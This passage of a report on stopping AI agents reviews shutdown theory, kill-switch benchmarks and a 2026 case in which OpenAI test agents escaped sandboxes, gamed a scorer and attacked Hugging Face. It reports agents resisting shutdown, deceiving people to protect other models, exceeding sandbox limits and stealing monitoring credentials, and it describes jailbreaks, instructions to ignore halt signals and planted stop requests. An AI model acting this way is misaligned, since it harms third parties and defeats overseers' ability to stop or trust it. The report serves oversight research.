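In each row, waiting is better only if the person would be wrong less often than the agent. This can change when the stakes are unequal, because even a very confident agent can have good reason to wait if the rare bad outcome is bad enough. For example, if an action is worth +10 with probability 99.9% and −1,000 otherwise, waiting is better as long as the person errs less than about 9% of the time.

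Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used a more refined model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They argue that an agent should not always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not defer to the child. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, because the original assumptions are usually unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the game and gives a similar warning about an agent that is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

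Designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with exaggerated doubts does less useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the agent has more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the agent can learn what the person wants only from the person's choice. An agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already described a similar case, in which an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction is unsure which drug produces the most of it. The agent would be willing to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

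The other main objection is that the agent and the person may have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, shows that an agent can have reason to disable its switch even when it shares the person's goals and the person is rational. For instance, the invoice agent may have seen proof that a supplier's new bank details are real. The accountant has not seen it, so she would sensibly block the payment. If the agent cannot show her the proof, it will estimate that bypassing her gives a better result. Giving the person more information can even make the agent less likely to wait for the person's decision.

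### Interruptions during learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions without being designed to. Orseau and Armstrong illustrated this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

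Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the robot learn as if nobody will interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, which its learning rule should ignore. Two standard learning algorithms differ in this respect. Sarsa evaluates an action partly by what the robot actually did next, including anything a person forced it to do. Q-learning evaluates it partly by the best action available next, so the forced one has no lasting influence. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

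Orseau and Armstrong's proof assumes that the designers have specified the right reward, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doubt anyone can do. It also requires the robot to keep exploring every situation. To allow this, Orseau and Armstrong let some button presses fail early in training, and the chance of failure shrinks towards zero as training continues. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, but an emergency stop on a machine has to work every time.

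Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classes the result as one part of corrigibility, because it covers only what an agent learns from past interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether their approach extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, without first estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models. An agent that never expects an interruption also won't prepare for one, so it might start a software migration minutes before a planned shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

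### Thornley's theorem and the case against it

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make it less likely to be pressed, or make it more likely to be pressed. Thorstad sets out the six assumptions behind Thornley's theorem. Most are standard rules of consistent choice, such as the rule that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most contested assumption is that the agent cares about what follows from tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

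Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects after shutdown. Most jobs go better if the agent stays on, so most agents would seem to have reason to resist shutdown.

Thorstad replies that the theorem doesn't account for the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also not want to tamper with the button after being asked to stop.

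Both points assume that training has given the agent roughly the right goals. An agent that cares only about paying invoices might understand why the accountant wants it to stop and still have no reason to comply. Thornley argues that it is hard to train agents to always do what people want, or specifically to avoid tampering with shutdown buttons. Thorstad thinks this difficulty falls far short of showing that an agent would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe. They therefore disagree mostly about how badly training can go wrong, which the theorem cannot settle.

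Thorstad's argument is also about existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. An agent might stop when warned of such a catastrophe but still resist an accountant who wants to interrupt an ordinary batch of payments. In experiments, some models have kept working after being notified that they were about to be shut down.

Krakovna and Kramar tried to show in 2023 that training could easily go wrong in this way. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. In some new situations, far more of those goals favour staying on than shutting down. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible because agents generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either, even if it has never come across one before.

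Thornley's own proposal avoids the theorem by giving the agent no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agent compares outcomes only between runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Thorstad describes, trained agents this way in a simple grid game, where they collected coins and could press a button for more time. The agents learned to choose almost at random between long and short games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

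Thorstad objects that extra time is often valuable. If a short game contains one coin and a long one contains 100, an agent that chooses between them at random collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The experiment also doesn't show that an agent with no preference about the game's length would obey a person's order to stop, because the game ends by itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines missing preferences of this kind with the uncertainty of the off-switch game, and adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the model.

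### Nayebi's ranked priorities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate scores in strict order of importance: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He chooses weights so large that success on the task can never make up for a failure to wait. For example, with weights of 100, 50, 40, 25 and 1 and a task score between −10 and 10, the agent loses 200 points by acting without approval and could gain at most 175 from the other four scores combined.

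Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy is always to wait for the person, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, an agent following this policy waits even for a person who often makes mistakes. Because it waits before every action, someone would have to approve 1,200 calls an hour if it made 20 a minute. A company would probably limit the rule to risky steps and lose the guarantee for the rest.

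Nayebi extends the result to longer tasks and to agents that launch others, provided each new agent inherits the same priorities. The chance of a violation then has an upper limit that depends on how accurately the agent has learned its scores. But each safety margin must exceed anything the agent could gain over all later steps. Under Nayebi's definitions, this is possible only if the agent values a reward one step ahead at less than a tenth of the same reward now. The limit also grows more than tenfold with each extra step, so it guarantees very little over a long task unless the learned scores are almost perfect.

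Soares and colleagues had objected ten years earlier to the similar idea of penalizing an agent for deception and for blocking the button. They argued that an agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Nayebi's ranking stops the agent from trading honesty for success on the task, but it doesn't close gaps in the definition of honesty. He accepts that the remaining risk depends on how well the training data covers real situations. He also notes that some of his proposed measurements work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), but agents that work for hours will need richer data.

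If an attacker may have altered the agent, no general test can determine whether it will ever break the rules. Such a test would also solve the halting problem, and mathematicians have proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually finish. Nayebi shows that testing a limited number of steps is feasible, but an agent that passes could still break the rules after those steps.

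### One agent, one person and a working button

Most of these models contain one agent and one person, with a button that works unless the agent interferes. They also depend on the person using the button well. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, and his guarantee of benefit assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping. The accountant who noticed the fraud only after two payments would not satisfy that assumption.

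A few models go further. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and counts the shutdown as complete only when any subagents have stopped too. This is much closer to a real stop, but the model assumes there is some way to tell whether every subagent has stopped, and it does not explain how an administrator would find them.

Agents that accept shutdown would make a network-wide stop easier, but corrigibility does not help with a copy that never receives the order to stop. Someone would still have to reach every copy and deal with any that had restarted.

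An agent also needs a rule for whose orders to accept. Orseau and Armstrong allow interruptions only in ways the designers have specified, such as a digitally signed message. Without such a limit, a competitor or a criminal could halt a company's agents just by telling them to stop. An external kill switch is a signal that someone with no access to the agent itself places in what the agent reads. The limit would block this signal too, unless the designers had agreed in advance to recognise it.

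## Experiments: whether agents halt when they are signalled to stop

Lee, Kim and Park, of POSTECH in South Korea, built a benchmark called KillBench to measure how often agents obey an external kill switch. They first posted it in November 2025 and have since revised it. In their scenario, someone has given an agent a harmful task on a website and will not stop it. The site's operators have no access to the agent, but they control the pages it reads.

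Other researchers have tested whether agents stop when the people they work for ask them to. The two lines of work should be considered together because an agent that obeys every stop message will also obey forged ones.

### How KillBench tests a signal

KillBench contains 550 harmful prompts covering eight kinds of misuse, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. All use known techniques for getting past a model's safety training. Another 250 harmless tasks test how a stop signal affects agents that don't need to be stopped. The agents worked in a closed test environment, on websites with invented data.

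Lee, Kim and Park set up the harmful agents in four ways:

- The default agent reads the text of each page.
- The multimodal agent also sees images of the page.
- The bypass agent has instructions from its operator to ignore any halt signal on a page.
- The uncensored agent runs an open-weight model from which somebody has removed the safety training.

They ran each of the first three on four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6) and the fourth on an altered version of Qwen 3.5. That makes thirteen combinations of agent and model, and they tried four signals on each:

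- The handwritten signal imitates an order from the agent's own platform.
- The legal warning announces that the site forbids automated visitors.
- The learned signal came out of a search. One model proposed texts, and a program repeatedly tried the 100 most promising on several other models to find the one that worked most widely.
- The optimised string is a run of characters with no plain meaning, which a program had tuned to make one small model refuse requests.

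The signal was always on the second page the agent opened, so every agent that got that far received it.

The main measure is a halt rate:

halt rate = trials in which the agent halts on first meeting the signal ÷ trials it had not already refused

A run counts as a halt if the agent stops at the step where it meets the signal or at the next one, and does not resume the task. The halt rate excludes prompts that the agent refuses at the outset. With the handwritten signal, the default agent on GPT-5.2 refused about 138 of the 550 prompts and halted in about 398 of the remaining 412, a halt rate of 96.6%. Dividing by all 550 would give 72.4%, which would make the signal look less effective by counting the initial refusals as failures to halt.

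### Which signals halted harmful agents

The learned signal halted 47.1% of the remaining trials on average and the handwritten one 46.3%. The legal warning managed 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. These averages hide large differences between agents:

| Agent | Learned | Handwritten | Legal warning | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 56.8% | 62.9% | 29.6% | 4.6% |
| Multimodal | 70.0% | 70.7% | 36.7% | 3.9% |
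| Bypass | 16.4% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Uncensored (one model) | 39.5% | 36.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Mean of all thirteen combinations | 47.1% | 46.3% | 22.6% | 3.7% |

The highest single halt rate was 98.1%, for the learned signal against the multimodal agent running on Grok 4.3. Halt rates also varied widely by model. Averaged over all the signals, they ranged from 8.9% for Gemma 4 to 46.2% for GPT-5.2.

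The results for the bypass agent matter most for stopping a determined attacker. One added instruction cut the handwritten signal's halt rate from 62.9% to 7.7%. Anyone who runs a harmful agent and has heard of such signals can easily add that instruction.

The uncensored agent, whose model had its safety training removed, ignored the legal warning almost completely but still halted in more than a third of trials with the learned or handwritten signal. Lee, Kim and Park argue that removing the training changes how a model responds to a user's requests but not its tendency to follow official-looking text on a page.

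The signal may not have caused all of GPT-5.2's halts. With no signal on the page, GPT-5.2 completed only 37.8% of the harmful prompts, so it refused far more of them than the roughly a quarter that the halt rate excludes. The evidence from Grok 4.3 is clearer, because it completed 92.7% of the prompts with no signal, while the default Grok agent completed only 10% when it met the handwritten signal.

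Lee, Kim and Park ran each combination only once, so the gap between 47.1% and 46.3% means little. They tested only web agents, and they recorded whether each agent halted, but not what harm it had done or would have done. They also made sure every agent received the signal, so their results overstate how well the signals would work on a real site. If only half the harmful agents on a site load the page with the signal, a signal that halts 47% of the agents that read it will halt about 24% of all the harmful agents.

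### What the same signals do to harmless agents

Lee, Kim and Park gave the 250 harmless tasks to an agent running on GPT-5.2, with and without each signal. The halting figures below are also for GPT-5.2 and are shares of all harmful trials, including those the agent had already refused.

| Signal | Harmful trials halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |
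| Learned | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Handwritten | 52.9% | 0.8% |

A stop signal of this kind affects any agent that reads it, including harmless ones. With the handwritten signal, harmless agents completed fewer than 1% of their tasks. The optimised string stopped fewer harmless agents, mainly because it rarely stopped any agent, but it still disrupted much of their work.

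The learned signal offers the best balance between stopping harmful agents and letting harmless ones work, plausibly because its effect depends a little on what the agent is doing. The search favoured texts that led a model to judge its task illegitimate over texts that simply ordered it to halt. Even so, the signal reduced harmless agents' successes by nearly three quarters.

The trade-off looks worse when harmful agents are rare. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop's website and ten of them are harmful. At the GPT-5.2 rates, the learned signal halts five of the ten. It also cuts the number of harmless agents that finish their tasks from about 779 to 218, so the shop loses roughly 112 legitimate tasks for each harmful agent it halts. A site that wants no automated visitors can accept that loss, but it would then be using the signal to ban agents in general.

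Site operators can limit the damage, as Lee, Kim and Park suggest, by putting the signal only on pages where misuse would be serious, such as payment or bulk-export pages. This would spare an agent that compares prices, but not the invoice agent, which has to use payment pages. The harmless tasks ran on only one model, so nobody knows yet whether they would be easier to spare on other models.

### Open requests from a server

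KillBench's more effective signals pressure the model or impersonate someone in authority. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested an open request instead. A server uses a fixed format to ask automated visitors to stay away, or to ask an agent already at work to halt, and the agent decides whether to comply. Websites similarly use a file called robots.txt to ask search engines to keep out of certain pages.

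Agents often followed the request to withdraw when it appeared at login. Across four commercial models, agents withdrew in 66 of 80 trials, with rates from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model's instructions could override the request. In a smaller test, GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials, but in only one of five when its instructions said the server's owner had authorised the work.

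Stopping an agent that had already started was much harder. Munirathinam had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carry out a short health check on a server, and sent a halt request after the first or second command. Neither model stopped in any of 40 trials. The agents never mentioned the request when it came at the end of a command's output. They acknowledged it every time it came as a message in the conversation, but finished the check anyway. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

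These are small tests by one author, on harmless tasks and mostly on models that companies have since replaced. They still distinguish two reasons an agent may not stop, which a single compliance figure combines. The agent may not notice a request in a page of data, or it may notice the request but prioritize its task. A more prominent signal helps only when the agent would otherwise miss the request.

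### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported the best-known experiment on the second problem. Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems. According to Thorstad, a notice partway through warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

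Nothing in those runs told the models to accept shutdown, so continuing with the assigned task was a fairly natural reading of their instructions. Schlatter and colleagues then added clearer ones:

| Instruction to the model | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Allowing it outranks every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

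Thorstad gives the later figures for Grok 4 alone, and other versions of the test produced higher rates. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, reports that the whole study included more than 100,000 trials and that the highest rate was 97%, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. According to Thorstad, the team told three models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It did not return when the team added that a more capable system would replace the model. When the team moved the shutdown request to the end of the task, where it no longer conflicted with the maths, all three models complied every time.

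Thorstad adds that the original study used one harmless task and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He thinks the study supports only weak conclusions about catastrophes. That seems right, and given DeepMind's results, an innate drive to survive is a poor explanation of these particular runs. But for a company with its own agents, the motive matters less than the behaviour. An accountant who tells the invoice agent to pay everything by Friday is unlikely to add that an order to stop comes first. The experiments suggest that the company should write that rule into the agent's standing instructions and test the wording on each model it uses.

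### Genuine and forged stop requests

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues reported a much broader test in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of agents working on software tasks, cut each recording short at a chosen point, inserted a stop request and recorded what a model did next. Thornley, whose shutdown theorem Thorstad criticises, is a co-author.

In earlier tests, a model could reasonably suspect that a stop request came from an attacker. This experiment addressed that weakness by letting the model ask the harness to check the request's digital signature before deciding whether to stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. The researchers tried six wordings on seven models at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

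Most responses complied. Across all seven models, 0.8% of responses did not comply on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug fixes, and 3.6% did not on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-chat, a set of real developers' sessions, the figure was 1.4%. The worst result was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. The same model's rate on SWE-bench was only 0.9%, so a company can't assume that a model that stops reliably in one kind of work will do so in another.

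Doubt about the sender explains only part of the failures to stop. In the SWE-chat tests, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses (under 1% of all SWE-chat responses) came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as the reason. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

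The team also ran the six requests as plain text, with no signature to check, and separately hid one of them in files and query results that the agent would read. In the hidden case, stopping is the mistake, because anyone who can edit a file could have written the message. The Terminal-Bench 2 results show how the two errors relate:

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
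|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for their operators were also the easiest for a stranger to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 planted requests. Fable 5 obeyed one, but it also carried on after 23% of the unsigned requests, which may have been sensible caution. Fable 5 stopped every time when it had a signature to check.

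Developers want agents to ignore instructions that strangers plant in web pages, since criminals use such instructions to hijack them. When a site uses an external kill switch, its halt signal reaches the agent by the same route, so every improvement in resisting planted instructions is likely to make the switch less effective. Signing the signal would help only if the agent's operator chose to trust the site's key, and the operator of a harmful agent would have no reason to.

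In 77% of the non-compliant responses in the unsigned tests, the model continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay. An alarm that looks for explicit refusals would miss most non-compliant responses, so a monitor has to check whether activity has ended.

Biyani and colleagues measured only the immediate response to one request. They blocked any further task commands, so the results don't show whether a model that carried on would have stopped a minute later. They also gave models no chance to prevent the request from arriving, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.

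A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Two other models judged how likely the recordings were to be tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark recordings received average scores of 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat recordings received 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat figures are therefore probably the better guide to ordinary use, although the models under test may judge the recordings differently.

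### Changing course, and shutting down other agents

People often want an agent to change what it is doing rather than stop, and this is harder to test. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted web agents partway through long tasks to add to a request, revise it or withdraw part of it. Agents built on six strong models often carried on with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new request. Operators who follow Check Point's advice to steer an agent before stopping it therefore need to check afterwards that it has followed the new instructions, especially if it had already changed records under the old ones.

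In the tests described so far, the model being tested was the one facing shutdown. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested what models do when another AI system faces shutdown. According to OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to keep other systems running, without being told to. Fortune (2026) reports that this happened more often when a model knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human loyalty from their training data or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, but there is little evidence yet for either explanation.

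Even without a settled explanation, the result matters to companies that use one agent to supervise another. If nobody can stop a faulty agent until its supervising agent reports the fault, the stop depends on the supervising agent's honesty. A company can avoid this by sending the supervised agent's logs directly to a person or an ordinary program, and by giving a person a switch that does not go through either agent.

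### Stops that do not need the agent's consent

These compliance rates measure whether an agent stops when asked, not whether an organisation can stop it. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen carried on after 47.5% of unsigned stop requests, but an administrator could still have stopped it by ending its harness's process.

Munirathinam compared letting agents decide whether to obey a halt request with having a small program enforce it. The program, which ran in the harness, scanned each tool result for the request and ended the agent's loop as soon as it appeared, before the model had another turn. Across six models, agents left to decide stopped in 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those 28 stops. The program stopped the agent in all 120 trials with no further actions, and it caused no false alarms in 60 trials without a halt request.

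The perfect score follows from the design, because the model has no part in the decision to stop once the program detects the signal. The trial adds evidence that the program worked with the real output of six models. The task was a simulation, and the program covers only agents whose operators have installed it and whose tool results all pass through it. As described, it checks for a known text rather than a signature, so a hostile website could halt the agent by displaying that text.

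None of these experiments tested for the other reasons enforced stops fail, such as a copied token, a forgotten connection or a second copy on an unlisted machine. They also do not show how often an agent with access to its own controls would disable them in ordinary work.

Asking an agent for an orderly stop first is still worthwhile, because the agent can report what remains undone. The organisation can set a time limit, after which it ends the process and revokes the credentials. A website dealing with a stranger's agent can refuse its requests or close its account, if it can tell which visitor is the agent. To end the agent's run, the website has to either rely on the agent to obey a stop signal or find someone who controls the machine, the model or the credentials.

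## Case reports: how agents and models were stopped in 2026

Experiments on stopping agents begin with the order to stop, but in a real incident people must first notice that something is wrong, identify the agent responsible and agree to stop it. In the largest incident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face, the victim had ended the attack about a week before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it.

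### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI ran the models without the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber requests, so that the tests would show the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents.

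The sandboxes shared a server for installing software packages, and agents discovered they could leave notes for one another on it. OpenAI later let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, which roughly 1,200 agents used.

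About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They gained administrator access to several groups of its machines and copied private data and source code. Around 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that they were trying to cheat the evaluation. METR thinks they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

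OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to the scorer. If that is right, the delay in stopping the agents had more to do with how people monitored them and made decisions than with the agents hiding from reviewers.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this behaviour. Agents reached the internet through the package server on 26 May, and at about that time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden connections. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

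The responders had an alert and a largely correct diagnosis, but no rule that made stopping the default. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

The agents went on using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it and created a permanent account for themselves. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. On 6 July it brought up a rebuilt server with none of the old messages, and on 7 July it resumed the cyber tests. At six minutes past midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. (All times here are UTC.)

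The stop of 5 July included most of the measures that official guidance recommends, but it failed for at least three reasons. OpenAI had closed particular routes, and the agents found others. The leaders of incident response had not realised how much communication between agents mattered, so the company restarted the tests without a way to prevent that communication. The experimental model had also done part of its training with access to an earlier message board and a route to the internet.

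The last of these is the hardest to fix. OpenAI later found that in rare cases training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels to work together. Wiping the server removed the messages but not whatever the model had learned. Restoring a known good state before a restart is much harder if the behavior is in the model's parameters.

### How the agents stopped

The attack took place mostly over a weekend. At 16:07 on Saturday 11 July, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face machine. According to OpenAI, agents went from access to that one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

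At about 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously. All eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR does not know why, but it thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, because the agents belonged to two batches that started at different times and METR didn't see them discussing a point at which many of them would run out of budget together. It did not examine the final moments of the runs to confirm this.

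OpenAI's list of key events has no entry for that moment. The cause could have been a crash, an automatic clean-up or a researcher ending an experiment for unrelated reasons. It cannot have been a deliberate response by OpenAI, which did not yet know about the attack.

The remaining agents carried on. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's detailed timeline by the IT company noze, gives 7,677 recovered actions for 11 July, 3,892 for 12 July and 1,130 for 13 July. Early on 13 July, agents were still copying source code. Part of the decline may also have occurred because the agents had found little at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

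Hugging Face ended the attack on Monday 13 July by cancelling credentials and cutting off network access. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to shut the agents out of a customer's computing environment they had taken over and were using as a base. The last recovered action was at 14:14, about 46 hours after the first command.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but according to noze, nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits the eventual detection to software that uses a language model to sort through alerts. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

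METR found that some agents kept running on OpenAI's machines after their access was cut off, and detected that their stolen keys had stopped working. One agent took an error to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that a token was no longer valid. Hugging Face could stop only what passed through its own systems, and when it disclosed the attack, it still did not know which model was behind it.

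When Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters worked as a stop on individual requests, but they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

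### OpenAI's ten-day shutdown

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents.

It made the connection because of a separate alert at 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package server. Responders later traced the requests to ExploitGym. In one of that day's tests, agents running on a different experimental model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server, and used them to regain administrator access six days after the original theft. Many of the earlier agents had stopped by then, but the keys and code they left still worked.

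Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had taken control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They had completed one of their assigned challenges three minutes before the shutdown began. The theft of the monitoring credentials shows why an organisation should keep its monitoring tools and kill switches out of reach of the agents they cover.

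In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. One of those accounts remained until 00:55, more than seven hours after the responders began stopping the tests.

Later that day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, which led the two companies to realise that they were probably investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

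OpenAI then prevented ExploitGym from running at all and initially blocked all outgoing connections from that research environment. Finding every copy of the experimental model took longer:

- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its model family, and they locked away the parameters.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and to others derived from it.
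- On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which had seen little use and which staff had identified only after the first shutdown.

OpenAI took ten days from the first alert to shut down the last known version, even though it owned the model, ran the inference and controlled the research environment. Anyone trying to find every copy of an agent across the internet would have none of these advantages.

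OpenAI also could not clean up alone, because its internal tests had affected the systems of at least three other companies. Agents had stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, used the environment hosted on Modal, and copied data into public areas of Hugging Face's site.

### Detection delay and the 30-minute rule

To stop a system, someone has to notice the problem, decide to act and carry out the decision. A better switch shortens only the last step, which was not the main delay in July.

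| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face machine | 11 July, 16:07 | – |
| Last recovered action at Hugging Face | 13 July, 14:14 | 46 hours |
| The alert that leads OpenAI to its own agents | 19 July, 12:03 | 5 days 22 hours |
| OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 19 July, 17:37 | 5½ hours |
| OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the model family | 29 July | About 10 days |

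If OpenAI could have ended every run the instant the alert arrived, it would have prevented five and a half hours of activity on its own network, but the break-in at Hugging Face was already over. To confine that break-in to one machine, someone would have had to notice it, decide what to do and act within a few hours on a Saturday.

OpenAI's revised procedure mainly concerns detecting problems and deciding whether to pause. The company is expanding its use of monitors that read both a model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. These monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

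The new rule changes what happens when responders are unsure. On 27 June, they had a genuine alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, if the rule also covers alerts from ordinary security tools. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come well before 14:43, when agents began taking the stored secrets.

The rule will also interrupt harmless work whenever staff cannot clear a false alarm within half an hour. This seems acceptable for internal tests, because pausing a test usually wastes only time and computing power.

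The procedure still relies on people answering their pages. OpenAI is working on a system that would end tests automatically if nobody responds within a short time, like a dead man's switch. It is also developing a tool to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent across the company. This tool might have shortened the ten-day shutdown, but only for versions of the model it could find.

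OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after studying the incident in detail, and METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned improvements. Even if the estimate is right, an earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, which did not happen in June.

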